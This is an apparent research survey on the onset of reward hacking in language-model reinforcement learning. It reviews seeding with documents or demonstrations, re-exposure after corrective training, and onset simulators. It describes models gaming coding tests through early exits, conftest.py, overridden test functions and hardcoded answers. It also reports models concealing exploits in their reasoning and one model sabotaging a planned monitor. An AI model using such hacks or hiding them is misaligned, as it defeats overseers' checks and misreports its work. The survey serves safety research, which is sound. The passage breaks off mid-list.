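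It is therefore unlikely that GPT-OSS was simply unwilling to cheat. When a prompt described the hacks before any reinforcement learning, the GPT-OSS models seeded with documents hacked more often than the originals, which was generally not true of Olmo. Without a reminder, GPT-OSS probably recalled the hacks too rarely for training to reinforce them. However, Yudelson and Ivanov trained the larger GPT-OSS model without seeding, on a more varied set of coding environments and with a curriculum to encourage exploration, and it found its first hacks fairly easily. The environment and the sampling settings may therefore matter as much as the documents.

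### Faster, slower and twice

The institute published its hack rates as curves and set no threshold for onset, so its findings on timing are mostly comparisons. A lower KL penalty led to earlier hacking. In a set of runs with the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, prompts that explained the hacks in detailed English produced hacking more consistently than prompts with full code or subtle hints. This is slightly surprising, because code that the model could copy should have worked at least as well if knowledge alone determined onset.

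In some long runs, the model learned to hack, its reward collapsed to nearly zero, and with further training it learned to hack again, more robustly. The clearest case was the larger Olmo model on an easier set of problems. In one of the main prompted runs, the same model learned to hack and then lost the behaviour. The institute has no explanation for the collapse but thinks it may be a fault of the training process.

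A failed attempt with well-placed tags still earns one point out of five, so if the plotted reward includes that point, a collapse to near zero means that the model also stopped placing the tags correctly. That would look more like a general breakdown than a return to honest work. Whatever its cause, the collapse makes it harder to date the onset of hacking. The usual definition dates onset to the first climb, but if a run stopped between the two climbs, a researcher who looked only at the final checkpoint could conclude that it never hacked.

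The models' written reasoning also does not reliably show when hacking began. The institute tracked it with a keyword search for hacking terms. With a higher KL penalty, the models often reasoned about an honest algorithm and then submitted a hack. In the runs with both documents and prompt, the larger Olmo model hacked without mentioning it. A keyword search also wrongly counts rollouts that mention `sys.exit(0)` only to reject it.

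### Four more models

Researchers at Meta and Duke University repeated the design with other models in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*: Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. They count a program as a hack only if it contains one of the three exploits, passes the leaky tests and fails the strict ones. This criterion is stricter than most and excludes exploits that never run and exploits attached to correct solutions.

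All four models learned to hack from documents alone within 500 steps. Gemma and Llama mostly used an early exit, while the larger Qwen model more often used `conftest.py`. The smaller Qwen model adopted the early exit later than the others and used it less. Because models given the same seed and training recipe can learn different hacks at different times, the onset measured on one model is a poor forecast for another.

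The Qwen models also wrote some programs that contained a table of the expected outputs, a hack the documents had not taught. The strict evaluator runs the same test inputs as the leaky one, so these programs passed both and counted as honest successes. They accounted for most of the Qwen models' apparent success on the strict tests. Onset here refers only to the three seeded exploits, and an unseeded one could have started earlier.

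The choice of rollouts also affects when hacking appears to begin. The team tested a checkpoint every 25 steps on 163 held-out problems, sampling one answer per problem at temperature zero. At that temperature the model always outputs its most probable next token, so a hack with a probability of 10 percent would mostly go undetected, then seem to appear all at once when it became the likeliest answer. The training rollouts, which were sampled at random, give a better record, and the published training curves use them.

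After the four models were trained on documents, a language-model judge found that the reasoning concealed the exploit in all of Gemma's confirmed hacks, 99.6 percent of Llama's, and about 30 percent of those by each Qwen model. Someone relying on Gemma's reasoning to detect its first hack would therefore have found none during the whole run.

### What the wording of a prompt does to onset

The same team's prompted runs come close to a clean test of disposition, because every prompt described the three hacks in the same words and only the sentences after the description changed. One version asked the model to hack because this would help developers find weak environments. Another told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. A third added nothing, a fourth told the model not to hack, and a fifth warned that only dangerously misaligned AIs would hack.

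All four models learned to hack under all five versions, mainly by exiting early. The two prohibitions delayed hacking and modestly reduced it. The UK institute found the same order when it tested six prompt endings on its smaller Olmo model, which learned to hack soonest under the prompts that encouraged it. Since the description of the hacks stayed the same, knowledge of the hacks can't explain these differences in timing.

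The effects of prompts on the onset of hacking don't require the gradual inner build-up that the precursor hypothesis describes. A prompt that asks for hacks raises the hack rate at step 0, and a higher starting rate should by itself make onset earlier. A prohibition lowers the starting rate, but the first few hacks that still occur earn reward anyway. To show that disposition affects onset beyond its effect on the starting rate, researchers would have to find two prompts with the same starting rate and different onsets.

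The comparison between prompts and documents is weaker than the comparison among prompts. In the Meta and Duke experiments, the prompted runs started from the developers' own instruction-tuned models, sampled 16 rollouts per problem and had no KL penalty. The document runs started from base models with new instruction tuning, sampled 32 rollouts per problem and had a KL penalty. Any of these differences could change when reward hacking begins.

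### Documents that condemn or deny the hacks

The Meta and Duke team generated 49,152 documents from seven facts, most of which describe reward hacking, or one of the three exploits, as misaligned. After two passes of fine-tuning on these documents, all four models still learned to cheat. Evidently, a document that condemns a hack can still give a model everything it needs for training to reinforce that hack.

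In one small, informal experiment, a researcher took the UK institute's documents and had a language model add warnings to the start and end of each one that its claims were false. The researcher then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on either the original documents or the versions with warnings, followed by GRPO on coding problems with faulty tests. A third group received the same reinforcement learning but no document training. The prompt gave no hints, and each group had two runs.

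The model learned about the hacks from the negated documents just as it did from the originals. Both groups of runs hacked at broadly similar rates, though the rates varied a good deal between runs, and the two runs without documents did not learn to hack. Taken at face value, this is evidence that documents make hacking start earlier and that their stance hardly matters.

But the models mostly wrote the expected answers into a lookup table instead of using `sys.exit(0)` or AlwaysEqual, as the documents had taught. In one rollout from the negated group, the model reasoned that it didn't need to override Python's comparison methods because matching the values was enough. A coding model can think of a lookup table without the documents, so missing knowledge is a poor explanation for why the other runs never hacked.

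Formatting offers a better explanation. The prompt limited reasoning to five sentences, and the models trained without documents spent most of their steps learning to be brief and to use the right layout. The models trained with documents followed that instruction better from the start, for reasons the researcher could not identify. They may have hacked sooner because they wrote short, well-formed answers sooner. Fine-tuning on a large corpus changes many things about a model besides its knowledge of the hacks.

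### Whether documents change disposition

In most of these experiments, knowledge and attitude came in the same package. The Anthropic study from January 2025 pulled them apart more carefully. Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, wrote two sets of documents about Claude. One states that Claude always hacks its reward when it has the chance, and the other that it never does. Both discuss the topic in similar vocabulary and neither contains a demonstration, so a difference between the resulting models has to come from the claims and can't be imitation. (Runs that begin with demonstrations are a separate case.)

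The team measured how often the models hacked on invented office tasks and how often their private reasoning aimed at maximising reward. The table gives the results before reinforcement learning for Claude Haiku and the largest of a series of internal models.

| Measure | No documents | "Always hacks" documents | "Never hacks" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Hacking, largest model | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
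| Reward-seeking reasoning, Haiku | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Reward-seeking reasoning, largest model | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |

Documents can therefore raise or lower a model's tendency to hack. However, one of the internal models did not hack more after the first set, and another did not hack less after the second. The tasks also defined hacking more loosely than coding experiments do. Some counted a response as a hack if it used pretentious language, which an honest model might also use.

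The effect was tiny in absolute terms on a coding task closer to those in seeded-exploit runs, where the model could see the grading code, including comments that pointed out a weakness. After a simple round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only format, Haiku tried to overwrite the test function in 0.09 percent of cases if it had trained on the "always hacks" documents, 0.02 percent if it had trained on no documents, and 0.01 percent if it had trained on the "never hacks" documents. Only the model trained on the "always hacks" documents ever succeeded, in 0.03 percent of cases.

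Even differences this small might matter for onset under the rules in the previous section. Suppose that a hack starts at 0.09 percent instead of 0.02 percent and that training rewards it. If each step adds the same amount to the log-odds, the hack takes over about 18 percent sooner. Under the square-root formula, it takes over in roughly half the time. If onset time is inversely proportional to exposure, as in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, the time falls by a factor of 4.5. But an evaluation of 200 outputs would usually find no hacks in either model. The UK institute's finding that documents "largely" left hacking unchanged is compatible with a shift of this size.

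The disposition also formed quickly, with both reasoning and behaviour changed by the first checkpoint, at step 16 of fine-tuning (about 15 million tokens). For the "always hacks" documents, the changes peaked at step 64 (about 59 million tokens) and then declined somewhat, possibly because of the learning-rate schedule. The UK institute's models trained on about 150 million tokens of documents, well past the point where a similar shift would have appeared. However, more realistic post-training brought attempts to overwrite tests back to zero or within error of it, although smaller effects on milder forms of hacking sometimes remained.

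Hu and colleagues also ran a toy version of the reinforcement-learning stage. After ordinary fine-tuning had suppressed reward-seeking reasoning, they trained the models in an environment that accepted both honest and hacked answers. All the models hacked more. Those with "always hacks" documents reasoned about reward notably more often afterwards, which suggests that the documents had an effect that wasn't visible in the models' behaviour at the start of training. But this difference was in reasoning after training, and the study doesn't show that these models began to hack earlier.

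### The best evidence that documents speed up hacking

Jose and Stastny come closest to measuring such an acceleration. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in the same environment with and without their pro-hacking documents. In both cases, the system prompt described the two available hacks, an early exit and hardcoded answers, with a worked example of each. They did five training runs without the documents and four with them. The model with documents learned to hack faster and more reliably. In nearly all of its runs, it was hacking after 10 to 15 of the 24 steps, or 40 to 60 problems at four per step.

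The design suggests that the documents' favourable tone contributed more than their facts. The model without documents could read about the same hacks in its prompt, so the documents should have added little if only knowledge mattered. Other explanations are possible, such as the documents making the hacks easier to recall even when the prompt describes them. A third set of runs, with approval removed from the documents and everything else unchanged, would help to distinguish between these explanations.

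The published curves may understate the difference because they average the hack rate only over runs that learned to hack. The researchers' phrase "more reliably" implies that more of the runs without documents had not started hacking by step 24. If so, excluding those runs makes the unseeded model seem to learn to hack faster than it did.

Jose and Stastny's main finding, however, is that the change in attitude was shallow. After fine-tuning on the documents, the model described reward hacking favourably, even under adversarial questioning, and approved of its own hacked answers. Yet it became more misaligned than the model trained without the documents. On a combined score from 0 to 1, the four runs with documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five runs without them ended between 0.25 and 0.36. The researchers had hoped that a model with such beliefs could learn to hack without becoming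 misaligned in other ways.

Some of that gap existed before reinforcement learning, because the documents had sharply raised the model's tendency to sabotage a planned monitoring system in one test. With that test excluded, the score of the model with documents still rose from 0.298 to 0.432 during training, while the other model's score rose from 0.265 to 0.298. Diluting the documents with more ordinary text did not remove the initial shift. An experimenter therefore can't ask a model for its opinion of hacking to confirm that a seed left its disposition unchanged or changed it as intended.

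General misalignment is also a poor proxy for a model's disposition to hack. In the UK experiments, fine-tuning on documents raised the misalignment scores of the larger Olmo model and the larger GPT-OSS model before any reinforcement learning, and had no significant effect on the two smaller models. However, only the two Olmo models later learned to hack. The most direct measure of disposition is still the hack rate at step 0, measured over enough rollouts to detect very low rates.

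### The missing comparison

Measuring how much a seed speeds up hacking requires two groups of runs that differ only in the seed, both with the loophole open. The speedup is the difference in when the two groups start hacking. Few of the experiments have both groups.

| Study | Seed | Same training, loophole open, without the seed | Loophole closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* | Neutral documents, prompts or both | None reported | Yes |
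| *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* | Condemning documents, or prompts | For two models, at the end of training only | None reported |
| Negated-document experiment | Original or negated documents | Yes, two runs | None reported |
| Hu and colleagues | Claims that Claude always or never hacks | Apparently, in a toy environment | None reported |
| Jose and Stastny | Approving documents | Without documents, but with the hacks in the prompt | Yes |

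A run with the loophole closed can't serve as a comparison for timing, because hacking has no onset in it. If `sys.exit(0)` no longer passes the tests, the hack earns no reward and never becomes common, whether or not the model knows about it. The UK institute instead used such runs to measure the side effects of training. Its smaller Olmo model drifted slightly towards misalignment even with the loopholes disabled. Without this control, the institute might have attributed the whole change to hacking.

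The UK runs are evidence that seeding Olmo with documents before reinforcement learning can lead to hacking, and that the same method did not produce hacking in GPT-OSS. They can't show that Olmo would have taken longer to hack without the documents. That is plausible, because the original Olmo models never hacked in the tests before training, but a finite number of tests could have missed a low rate of hacking that training could have reinforced.

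The Meta and Duke team also built control versions of the larger Qwen model and Gemma, some with reinforcement learning but no documents and others with documents but no reinforcement learning. Both kinds rarely passed even the leaky tests. A confirmed hack has to pass those tests, so neither kind can have hacked often. These models seem to have needed both stages to become frequent hackers within the training budget. The team built the controls to see whether hacking spreads between agents and reports only how they behaved at the end, so the number of steps that the documents saved is unknown.

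The negated-document experiment has the right comparison group but too few runs. Even if all four runs with documents had started to hack before both runs without them, chance alone would produce that order one time in 15. Deng and colleagues also found that runs with identical settings can start hacking at quite different times, so a modest acceleration would be hard to detect even with five runs in each group.

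Removing the format problem in that experiment would require training the unseeded model on the same amount of unrelated text, followed by the same instruction tuning. More runs would not remove it. Researchers would also need to repeat the document fine-tuning with different random seeds, because the seed can matter as much as the documents' content. In the negated-document experiment, the misalignment score before reinforcement learning was 0.062 for the original documents and 0.147 for the negated ones with one seed. With another seed, the scores were 0.142 and 0.073, so which version did more harm depended on the seed. Most of these studies ran reinforcement learning several times from a single fine-tuned model, which can't reveal this variation.

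## Runs in which the model has already practised the hack

Demonstrations are complete attempts at a task that contain the hack. Training on them teaches a model to write the hack where it earns reward, whereas training on documents about the hack teaches it to write prose about it. Demonstrations and earlier reinforcement learning that rewarded the hack should therefore both bring the onset of hacking forward more than documents do. *Countdown-Code* provides the main evidence on demonstrations, and Beigi and colleagues tested earlier reinforcement learning.

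### Why a demonstration is a stronger seed than a description

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability that it gives response $y$ to task $x$ is a product of many smaller probabilities:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Fine-tuning on a demonstration raises these factors directly. In *Countdown-Code*, for example, the model has to return a test file whose checking function begins with the line `import re`. The model can cheat by writing `return True` instead of copying that line. If it copies the line 9,999 times out of 10,000, this hack has a probability of at most 0.01 percent, however well the model could explain the trick.

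A demonstration trains the model to choose the hack after the same text that precedes it in the real task. A document about the hack trains different choices in a different context, so it affects the task only if the model generalises from it. This generalisation was weak in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, where models that readily named the hacks almost never used them before reinforcement learning.

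*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) draws a similar contrast to explain why its regularisation method suppressed hacking during reinforcement learning. Demonstrations teach a behaviour directly, whereas reinforcement learning can reinforce it only after the model samples it.

### The Countdown-Code task

Countdown is a number puzzle in which the player uses ordinary arithmetic to reach a target from a few given numbers, using each number exactly once. One puzzle in *Countdown-Code* gives 6, 83, 96 and 10 with a target of 57, and a correct answer is 83 − 96 ÷ 6 − 10.

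The model receives the puzzle as two Python files. `solution.py` holds the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the answer, and `test.py` holds the function that checks the answer. The model has to return edited versions of both, and according to the prompt it will earn reward only if the test passes and the format is right. It can therefore cheat by rewriting the check, or by changing the numbers or the target to fit an answer it already has.

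The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test accepts the returned answer, and the true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. A rollout counts as a hack if it earns the proxy reward but not the true reward, so the researchers can measure hacking exactly, without a language-model judge. Training uses the proxy reward plus a small format reward, and never the true reward.

The demonstrations came from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The researchers collected about 16,000 of its attempts and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to clean such data. This filter can't remove hacks, because hacks pass too. About 1.2 percent of the remaining attempts, or roughly 190, were hacks. The model hadn't been asked to cheat, but sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution.

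The researchers tested eight models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models for five passes over the demonstrations, then trained them with GRPO for five passes over 4,000 new puzzles. Each GRPO batch had 32 puzzles with eight rollouts per puzzle, so this stage ran for about 625 steps of 256 rollouts.

### Hacking with and without contaminated demonstrations

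When reinforcement learning started from the released versions of the models, six of the eight got better at the puzzles and did not learn to hack, although the loophole was open throughout. The other two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, found a hack without any demonstrations.

Fine-tuning on the o4-mini attempts changed the outcome for most of the other six. *Countdown-Code* reports its hack rates as curves, so the table gives only the values stated in the paper's text.

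| Starting point | First 100 steps | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Six released models, no demonstrations | No hacking learned | No hacking learned |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 1.2% hacks | Near zero, then hacking begins | Peak of 80–90% |
| Qwen3-8B, 1.2% hacks | Near zero, then hacking begins | Peak of 80–90%, after a slower climb |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, 1.2% hacks | Near zero at the start | Below 20% |
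| Llama 3.1 8B, 1.2% hacks | Near zero | Near zero |

A hundred steps is less than one pass over the puzzles. The curves can't show when the hacking began much more precisely than that, because the researchers smoothed them with a rolling average and set no threshold.

Fine-tuning also taught the models the answer format and a style of reasoning, and these alone could have made hacking easier. However, the demonstrated hacks seem to have mattered too, because the smaller models hacked more when hacks made up a larger share of the demonstrations.

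To test whether the share of hacks in the demonstrations matters, the researchers made three more sets by removing honest attempts until hacks made up 5, 10 and 20 percent. Hacking then emerged reliably in the smaller models, even at 5 percent. The models also had far fewer honest attempts to learn from, so the higher share of hacks may not be the only reason.

The claim that about 1 percent contamination is enough therefore holds only for some models. Llama 3.1 8B resisted, though it is as large as the Qwen models that hacked most. *Countdown-Code* suggests that architecture or pretraining may explain the difference but doesn't test either. It attributes the Qwen 3 models' slow climb to their strong training in mathematics, which would let them solve more puzzles honestly at first. This agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding that a hack gains little while honest answers pass.

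### How 190 examples could be enough

A small amount of contamination can matter this much because reinforcement learning needs only a few hacks to start from. If a fine-tuned model reproduced the mix of its training data, it would hack in about 1.2 percent of rollouts, or three times per step. Some of the released models may have started a hundred times lower, at one hack every 30 steps or so. Both rates would look like zero on a plot that runs to 100 percent. *Countdown-Code* doesn't give the starting rates precisely enough to show how much of the difference they explain.

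The models also learned from the demonstrations when to hack. o4-mini cheated after failing to find an answer, so the examples associate the hack with failure. Hacking also gains the most reward relative to other rollouts on puzzles where honest attempts fail. In one published attempt at the puzzle above, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reasons that an exhaustive search has found no solution, even though a solution exists, and then rewrites the check to return "true".

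The kind of hack the models used is further evidence that they were imitating demonstrations. Nearly all of the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model's hacks rewrote the test file. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had no demonstrations, never touched the test file and always changed the target instead. On the same puzzle, it reached 175 and set the target to 175. Part of this contrast may come from differences between the two models. A cleaner comparison would train one model with and without demonstrations.

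The 3-billion-parameter model hacked in about 60 percent of cases whether the researchers sampled its answers at random or always took the most probable token. But the fine-tuned model hacked in 85.0 percent of cases under random sampling and 96.3 percent when the researchers always took the most probable token. The researchers interpret this as a form of mode collapse, in which one response has come to dominate the others.

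Fine-tuning on demonstrations is strictly imitation rather than practice, because the model receives no reward for the hack. In *Countdown-Code*, the model first practises the hack for reward during reinforcement learning. To find out how rewarded practice affects a later onset of hacking, researchers need a model that has hacked for reward, stopped, and then has another chance to hack.

### The re-exposure test

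Beigi and colleagues created such a model. They copied their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, at about step 180, when it was hacking in 40 percent of rollouts. They then continued training the copy with the gold reward, without telling it about the change. The hack rate fell to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent. After 80 steps they restored the hackable reward.

| Stage | Hack rate |
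|---|---|
| Original training, about step 164 | 25% (onset) |
| Original training, about step 180 | 40% |
| After 20 steps of gold reward | 6% |
| After 80 steps of gold reward | 3% |
| 22 steps after the hackable reward returned | 25% |

Hacking thus returned to the onset threshold in 22 steps, about 7.5 times as fast as the first time, when it took 164. This is a single comparison, but the difference is far larger than the variation Deng and colleagues found between sets of identical runs, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. A low hack rate after corrective training is therefore a poor predictor of how soon hacking would return if the loophole reopened.

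Throughout the gold-reward stage, the researchers also asked the model their three questions about correctness, test acceptance and exploits. The share of hacked solutions for which it gave strong answers to all three stayed at about 73 percent. The researchers conclude that gold reward suppressed the use of the exploits but did not remove the underlying capability, and that this is consistent with the fast return of hacking.

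### Whether knowledge caused the speed-up

The copied model kept more than its knowledge of how to hack. Its weights had been through 180 steps of training that increasingly rewarded hacking, and it still hacked in 3 percent of rollouts when the loophole reopened. At that rate, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one hack about 22 percent of the time, so GRPO had hacks to reinforce almost immediately. The chance-success account predicts a fast return to hacking from this rate alone, so the result doesn't show that the model hacked sooner because it still knew how.

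The comparison with step 0 also makes the return look more unusual than it was. In the original run, the hack rate rose over roughly the last 60 of 200 steps, so the climb from a low rate to 25 percent took perhaps 25 steps, about as long as the return. The practised model mostly skipped the first 140 steps, when hacking was rare, and doesn't seem to have climbed much faster than the original after that. A fair test of knowledge would compare the practised model with one that also hacks 3 percent of the time but lacks the knowledge.

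Another branch of the same experiment came close to providing one. Beigi and colleagues gave a copy of the step-180 model random rewards, and after 70 steps its score on the questions had dropped to about 15 percent, while hack-like responses remained at 4 to 7 percent. They restored the hackable reward only in the gold branch. Had they also restored it in the random branch, they would have had two models with similar hack rates and very different scores. A slower return in the random branch would have been evidence that the knowledge matters. (Random rewards may also damage a model in other ways, so even this result would have needed some caution.)

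A second useful control would be to train the original model on the gold reward before opening the loophole, because some of the 164 steps may have gone into learning the task's format.

*Countdown-Code* offers some evidence that lack of knowledge isn't what keeps models from hacking. Every model's prompt included the whole test file and asked for an edited version of it, so the loophole was visible in every rollout, even to the six models that never hacked without demonstrations. Those models may still have failed to recognise it, but the demonstrations did more than reveal that the file was editable.

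A model that has practised a hack may not need to reason about it. In a comment on *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a reader described deleting the reasoning from the output of one of the published checkpoints and letting the model continue from there. The model still hacked in all 20 samples. This check was informal, and the model could have copied the hacks from the prompt if the prompt described them. Still, the result suggests that a well-practised hack can become a habit that no longer requires the deliberation that may have accompanied it at first.

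Such habits can be tied to a particular prompt. In one experiment in *Countdown-Code*, the training prompt included a sentence describing the loophole. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B then hacked at rates near 100 percent, but almost stopped once the researchers removed the sentence. The models presumably still knew the hack and had practised it heavily, but that wasn't enough to make them use it under a different prompt. The experiment didn't test how quickly hacking would return if reinforcement learning continued without the sentence.

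Even matching the starting hack rates would not fully isolate knowledge. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive how hacking grows in an idealised version of reinforcement learning without sampling noise. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are hacks. The log-odds of $q$, written $z$, change at the rate

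$$\dot z = p(1-p)\left[(\bar s_H-\bar s_G)^{\top}(\bar s_G-\bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H-\bar s_G\rVert^2\right]$$

where $\bar s_H$, $\bar s_G$ and $\bar s_N$ are the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make hacks, correct responses and rejected responses more likely. The term with $q$ is never negative and grows as hacks become more common, which is why a head start feeds on itself. The other term is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. If it is negative, it can slow hacking or reverse it.

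Demonstrations and earlier practice raise $q$, but they also change the parameters, which changes all three directions. Hacking can therefore increase at different speeds in two models that have the same hack rate and the same knowledge. This may help explain why Deng and colleagues found that a model's initial tendency to hack doesn't determine onset by itself.

There is some evidence that training a model on descriptions of a behaviour can speed up later training in that behaviour. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a model on statements about fictional chatbots, including one called Axolotl that answers with words that begin with a vowel. The model saw no examples of the behaviour at this stage. When the researchers then trained it in rounds to behave like Axolotl, it learned more readily than a model that had not seen the statements. It also increasingly identified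 itself as Axolotl, which suggests it was connecting the behaviour to the description.

The behaviour in that experiment was harmless, though, and there was no loophole. The comparison model also received no fine-tuning in place of the statements, so some of the advantage could come from fine-tuning in general. A direct test for reward hacking would seed one group of models with documents and another with demonstrations, adjust the amount of each until both groups hacked equally often at step 0, and compare their onsets with those of an unseeded group.

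A released model used for the unseeded group may already have practised hacks during its developer's own reinforcement learning. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) avoids this problem by using models from late 2024, before reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards became a standard part of training. With later models, researchers often can't tell whether a hack that appears without seeding is new to the model or left over from earlier training.

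## Runs with a planted loophole and no planted knowledge

A seeded model that starts to hack at step 15 is early only if an unseeded model would have started later. Several groups have trained unseeded models with a loophole left open, some of them hundreds of times, although none did so to provide a comparison for seeding. Their onsets can't be compared directly with the seeded ones because the models, problems and thresholds differ. But these runs do show what changes the onset without seeding, and how much it varies by chance alone.

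Three of the studies planted nearly the same loophole. The model has to solve problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, and a function called `run_tests()` checks its solution. If the model's own file defines a function with that name, the evaluator runs the model's version instead, and a version that checks nothing always passes. A program earns 0.5 points for compiling and another 3 for passing, so a working hack earns as much as a correct solution. Deng and colleagues did most of their runs with this loophole. *From Rebound to Remedy* tested it on two small models from 2024. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, did ten ordinary hacking runs per setting as a baseline.

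None of these groups told the model about the trick, but two of them named `run_tests()` in the prompt, which is a small hint. Those two also trained Qwen 3 models, which may have used similar hacks during their developer's reinforcement learning.

### What changes the onset

Deng and colleagues define a "recipe" as a combination of a starting model, an order of problems and training settings such as the learning rate. They ran 33 recipes, most of them several times, with the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3. Of their 325 runs, 305 used the `run_tests()` loophole on 992 medium and hard problems.

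The other 20 runs used a second loophole on 950 problems. The prompt contains a few example tests and an instruction to write "the most minimalist" code that passes them. The evaluator gives full reward to any program that passes these tests, so the model can write the example answers directly into its code. The researchers count a rollout as a hack only if it passes every example and none of the hidden tests, which excludes genuine attempts that fail only on some unusual cases. The prompt comes close to suggesting the shortcut, so the runs provide little evidence about how long a model would take to find it unprompted.

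The onset of reward hacking depended on every part of the training recipe that the researchers varied. With the same starting model, changing the order of the problems, the number of rollouts per prompt or the learning rate could shift onset substantially. The starting model also mattered, though a higher baseline rate did not always mean an earlier onset.

With more rollouts per prompt, onset came after fewer steps, but each step was also larger. At 64 rollouts per prompt, a step contains 1,024 rollouts instead of the usual 256, so a run that reaches onset in half as many steps has still sampled twice as many rollouts.

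Putting the easy problems first, a common practice, led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when correct answers are too rare to compete with hacks. This explanation fits the results of Lyu and colleagues.

Some of the effect may come from how the researchers measure onset. They count hacks among the rollouts of a single step, which normally covers only 16 of the 992 problems. Those 16 are a fair sample when the problems are in random order, but when the problems are sorted, some steps contain only problems on which hacks are common. In such a step, hacks can make up half of the rollouts even when the hack rate across all problems is much lower.

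### How the simulator works

Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict when reward hacking will begin under a training recipe without running the recipe. For each problem, the simulator tracks the probabilities that a rollout is correct, a hack, or anything else. For the main loophole, the researchers estimated the starting probabilities by sampling the model 1,024 times on each problem before any reinforcement learning.

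To simulate a training step, the program takes the problems that the recipe schedules for that step and randomly draws outcomes for a group of, say, 16 rollouts on each problem. It compares each outcome's reward with the other rewards in its group, as GRPO does. Then it adjusts the probabilities for all the problems, including those outside the batch.

The adjustment acts on log-odds, so the probabilities can't leave the range from 0 to 1. Let $\Delta_i$ be the total shift for problem $i$ so far, with one entry for correct answers and one for hacks, both starting at zero. Leaving out a term that smooths the changes over time, the update is

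$$\Delta_i \leftarrow \Delta_i + \eta\,(A_i \odot \Delta_i + b_i)$$

where $\eta$ follows the learning rate and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The outcomes in the batch determine both $b_i$, a direct push on the problem, and $A_i$, which makes the existing shift grow or shrink. Suppose a problem starts with 1 percent hacks, 20 percent correct answers and 79 percent other failures. A shift of 1 in the entry for hacks multiplies the odds of a hack against another failure by about 2.7, which raises the hack rate from 1 percent to 2.7 percent.

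In the simulator, what the model learns on one problem can affect its behaviour on others, so a rewarded hack can make hacks more likely on problems the model has not yet reached. The simulator gives each combination of problem and behaviour a few numbers for how strongly it affects the rest and a few for how strongly it responds, and multiplies these to get the influence of one combination on another. With 992 problems and two kinds of behaviour, setting each influence separately would require nearly four million numbers.

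The researchers fit these numbers to real reference runs by choosing the values that make the recorded outcomes most probable. They then simulate each new recipe 100 times to get a range of predicted onsets.

### How well it predicts

In the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, all with one recipe, and predicted the onset for eight recipes with the larger model. They repeatedly split the ten real runs of each of these eight recipes at random, using five to score the predictions and the other five as a rival predictor.

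| Measure | Simulator | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation between predicted and observed onsets | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss for the step by which a fifth of runs have hacked | 7.9% | 8.3% |

The simulation predicts a recipe better than five real runs of that recipe do because the median of five runs is noisy. The five scoring runs are equally noisy, which limits how well any predictor can do. If two halves of the same ten runs differ by 23.5 percent, the median of all ten should lie about midway between them, roughly 12 percent from each. The simulator's error is about that size, so it did about as well as the median of all ten runs would have.

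It has a smaller advantage for early onsets, which matter most to a developer who wants to stop training before hacking takes over. With 32 rollouts per prompt, its loss on that measure was 14.4 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for five real runs.

The simulator takes little compute to use once the reference runs exist. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU hours, whereas a single run of the larger model takes about 49. But estimating the starting probabilities requires about a million rollouts from the larger model. That is the number produced by about 17 average training runs, though these rollouts don't require compute for updating the model. The simulator also has to replace any estimated probability of zero with a small positive number, so if sampling never turns up the hack, the predicted onset depends partly on a number the researchers chose.

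The simulator predicted the typical onset of hacking about as accurately as the test could measure, even though it includes nothing about what the model knows or how it reasons. Little of the difference in onset between these recipes is therefore left for a precursor to explain. A precursor could still help predict which of ten runs with the same recipe will hack first, which the simulator doesn't attempt. The simulator's fitted influences between problems could also reflect internal changes in the model that make a hack spread.

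Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose problem orders that would delay hacking. They designed several orders by hand, picked the four that did best in simulation, and trained real models with them. On average, onset came 96.6 percent later than with four standard orders: random, easiest first, most hackable first and most hackable last. The share of honest correct answers before onset was also 4.7 percent higher in relative terms.

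This shows that reordering the same problems can nearly double the time before hacking dominates. It is weaker evidence for the simulator, because the researchers did not train models with the hand-made orders that it had rated poorly. People trying to design safer orders might have beaten the standard ones without the simulator.

### Attempts and successes have different onsets

*From Rebound to Remedy* shows that the `run_tests()` hack can appear, fade and return. The researchers trained Phi-4-mini-instruct, with about 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 200 steps. Training went through the same three phases in both models, with five random seeds each:

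- **Up to about step 10:** many rollouts define their own `run_tests()` from the very first step, but most of these attempts fail. The model fills the function with assertions that its own solution doesn't pass.
- **From about step 10 to step 25:** the model mostly stops writing its own tests and tries to solve the problems, with little success.
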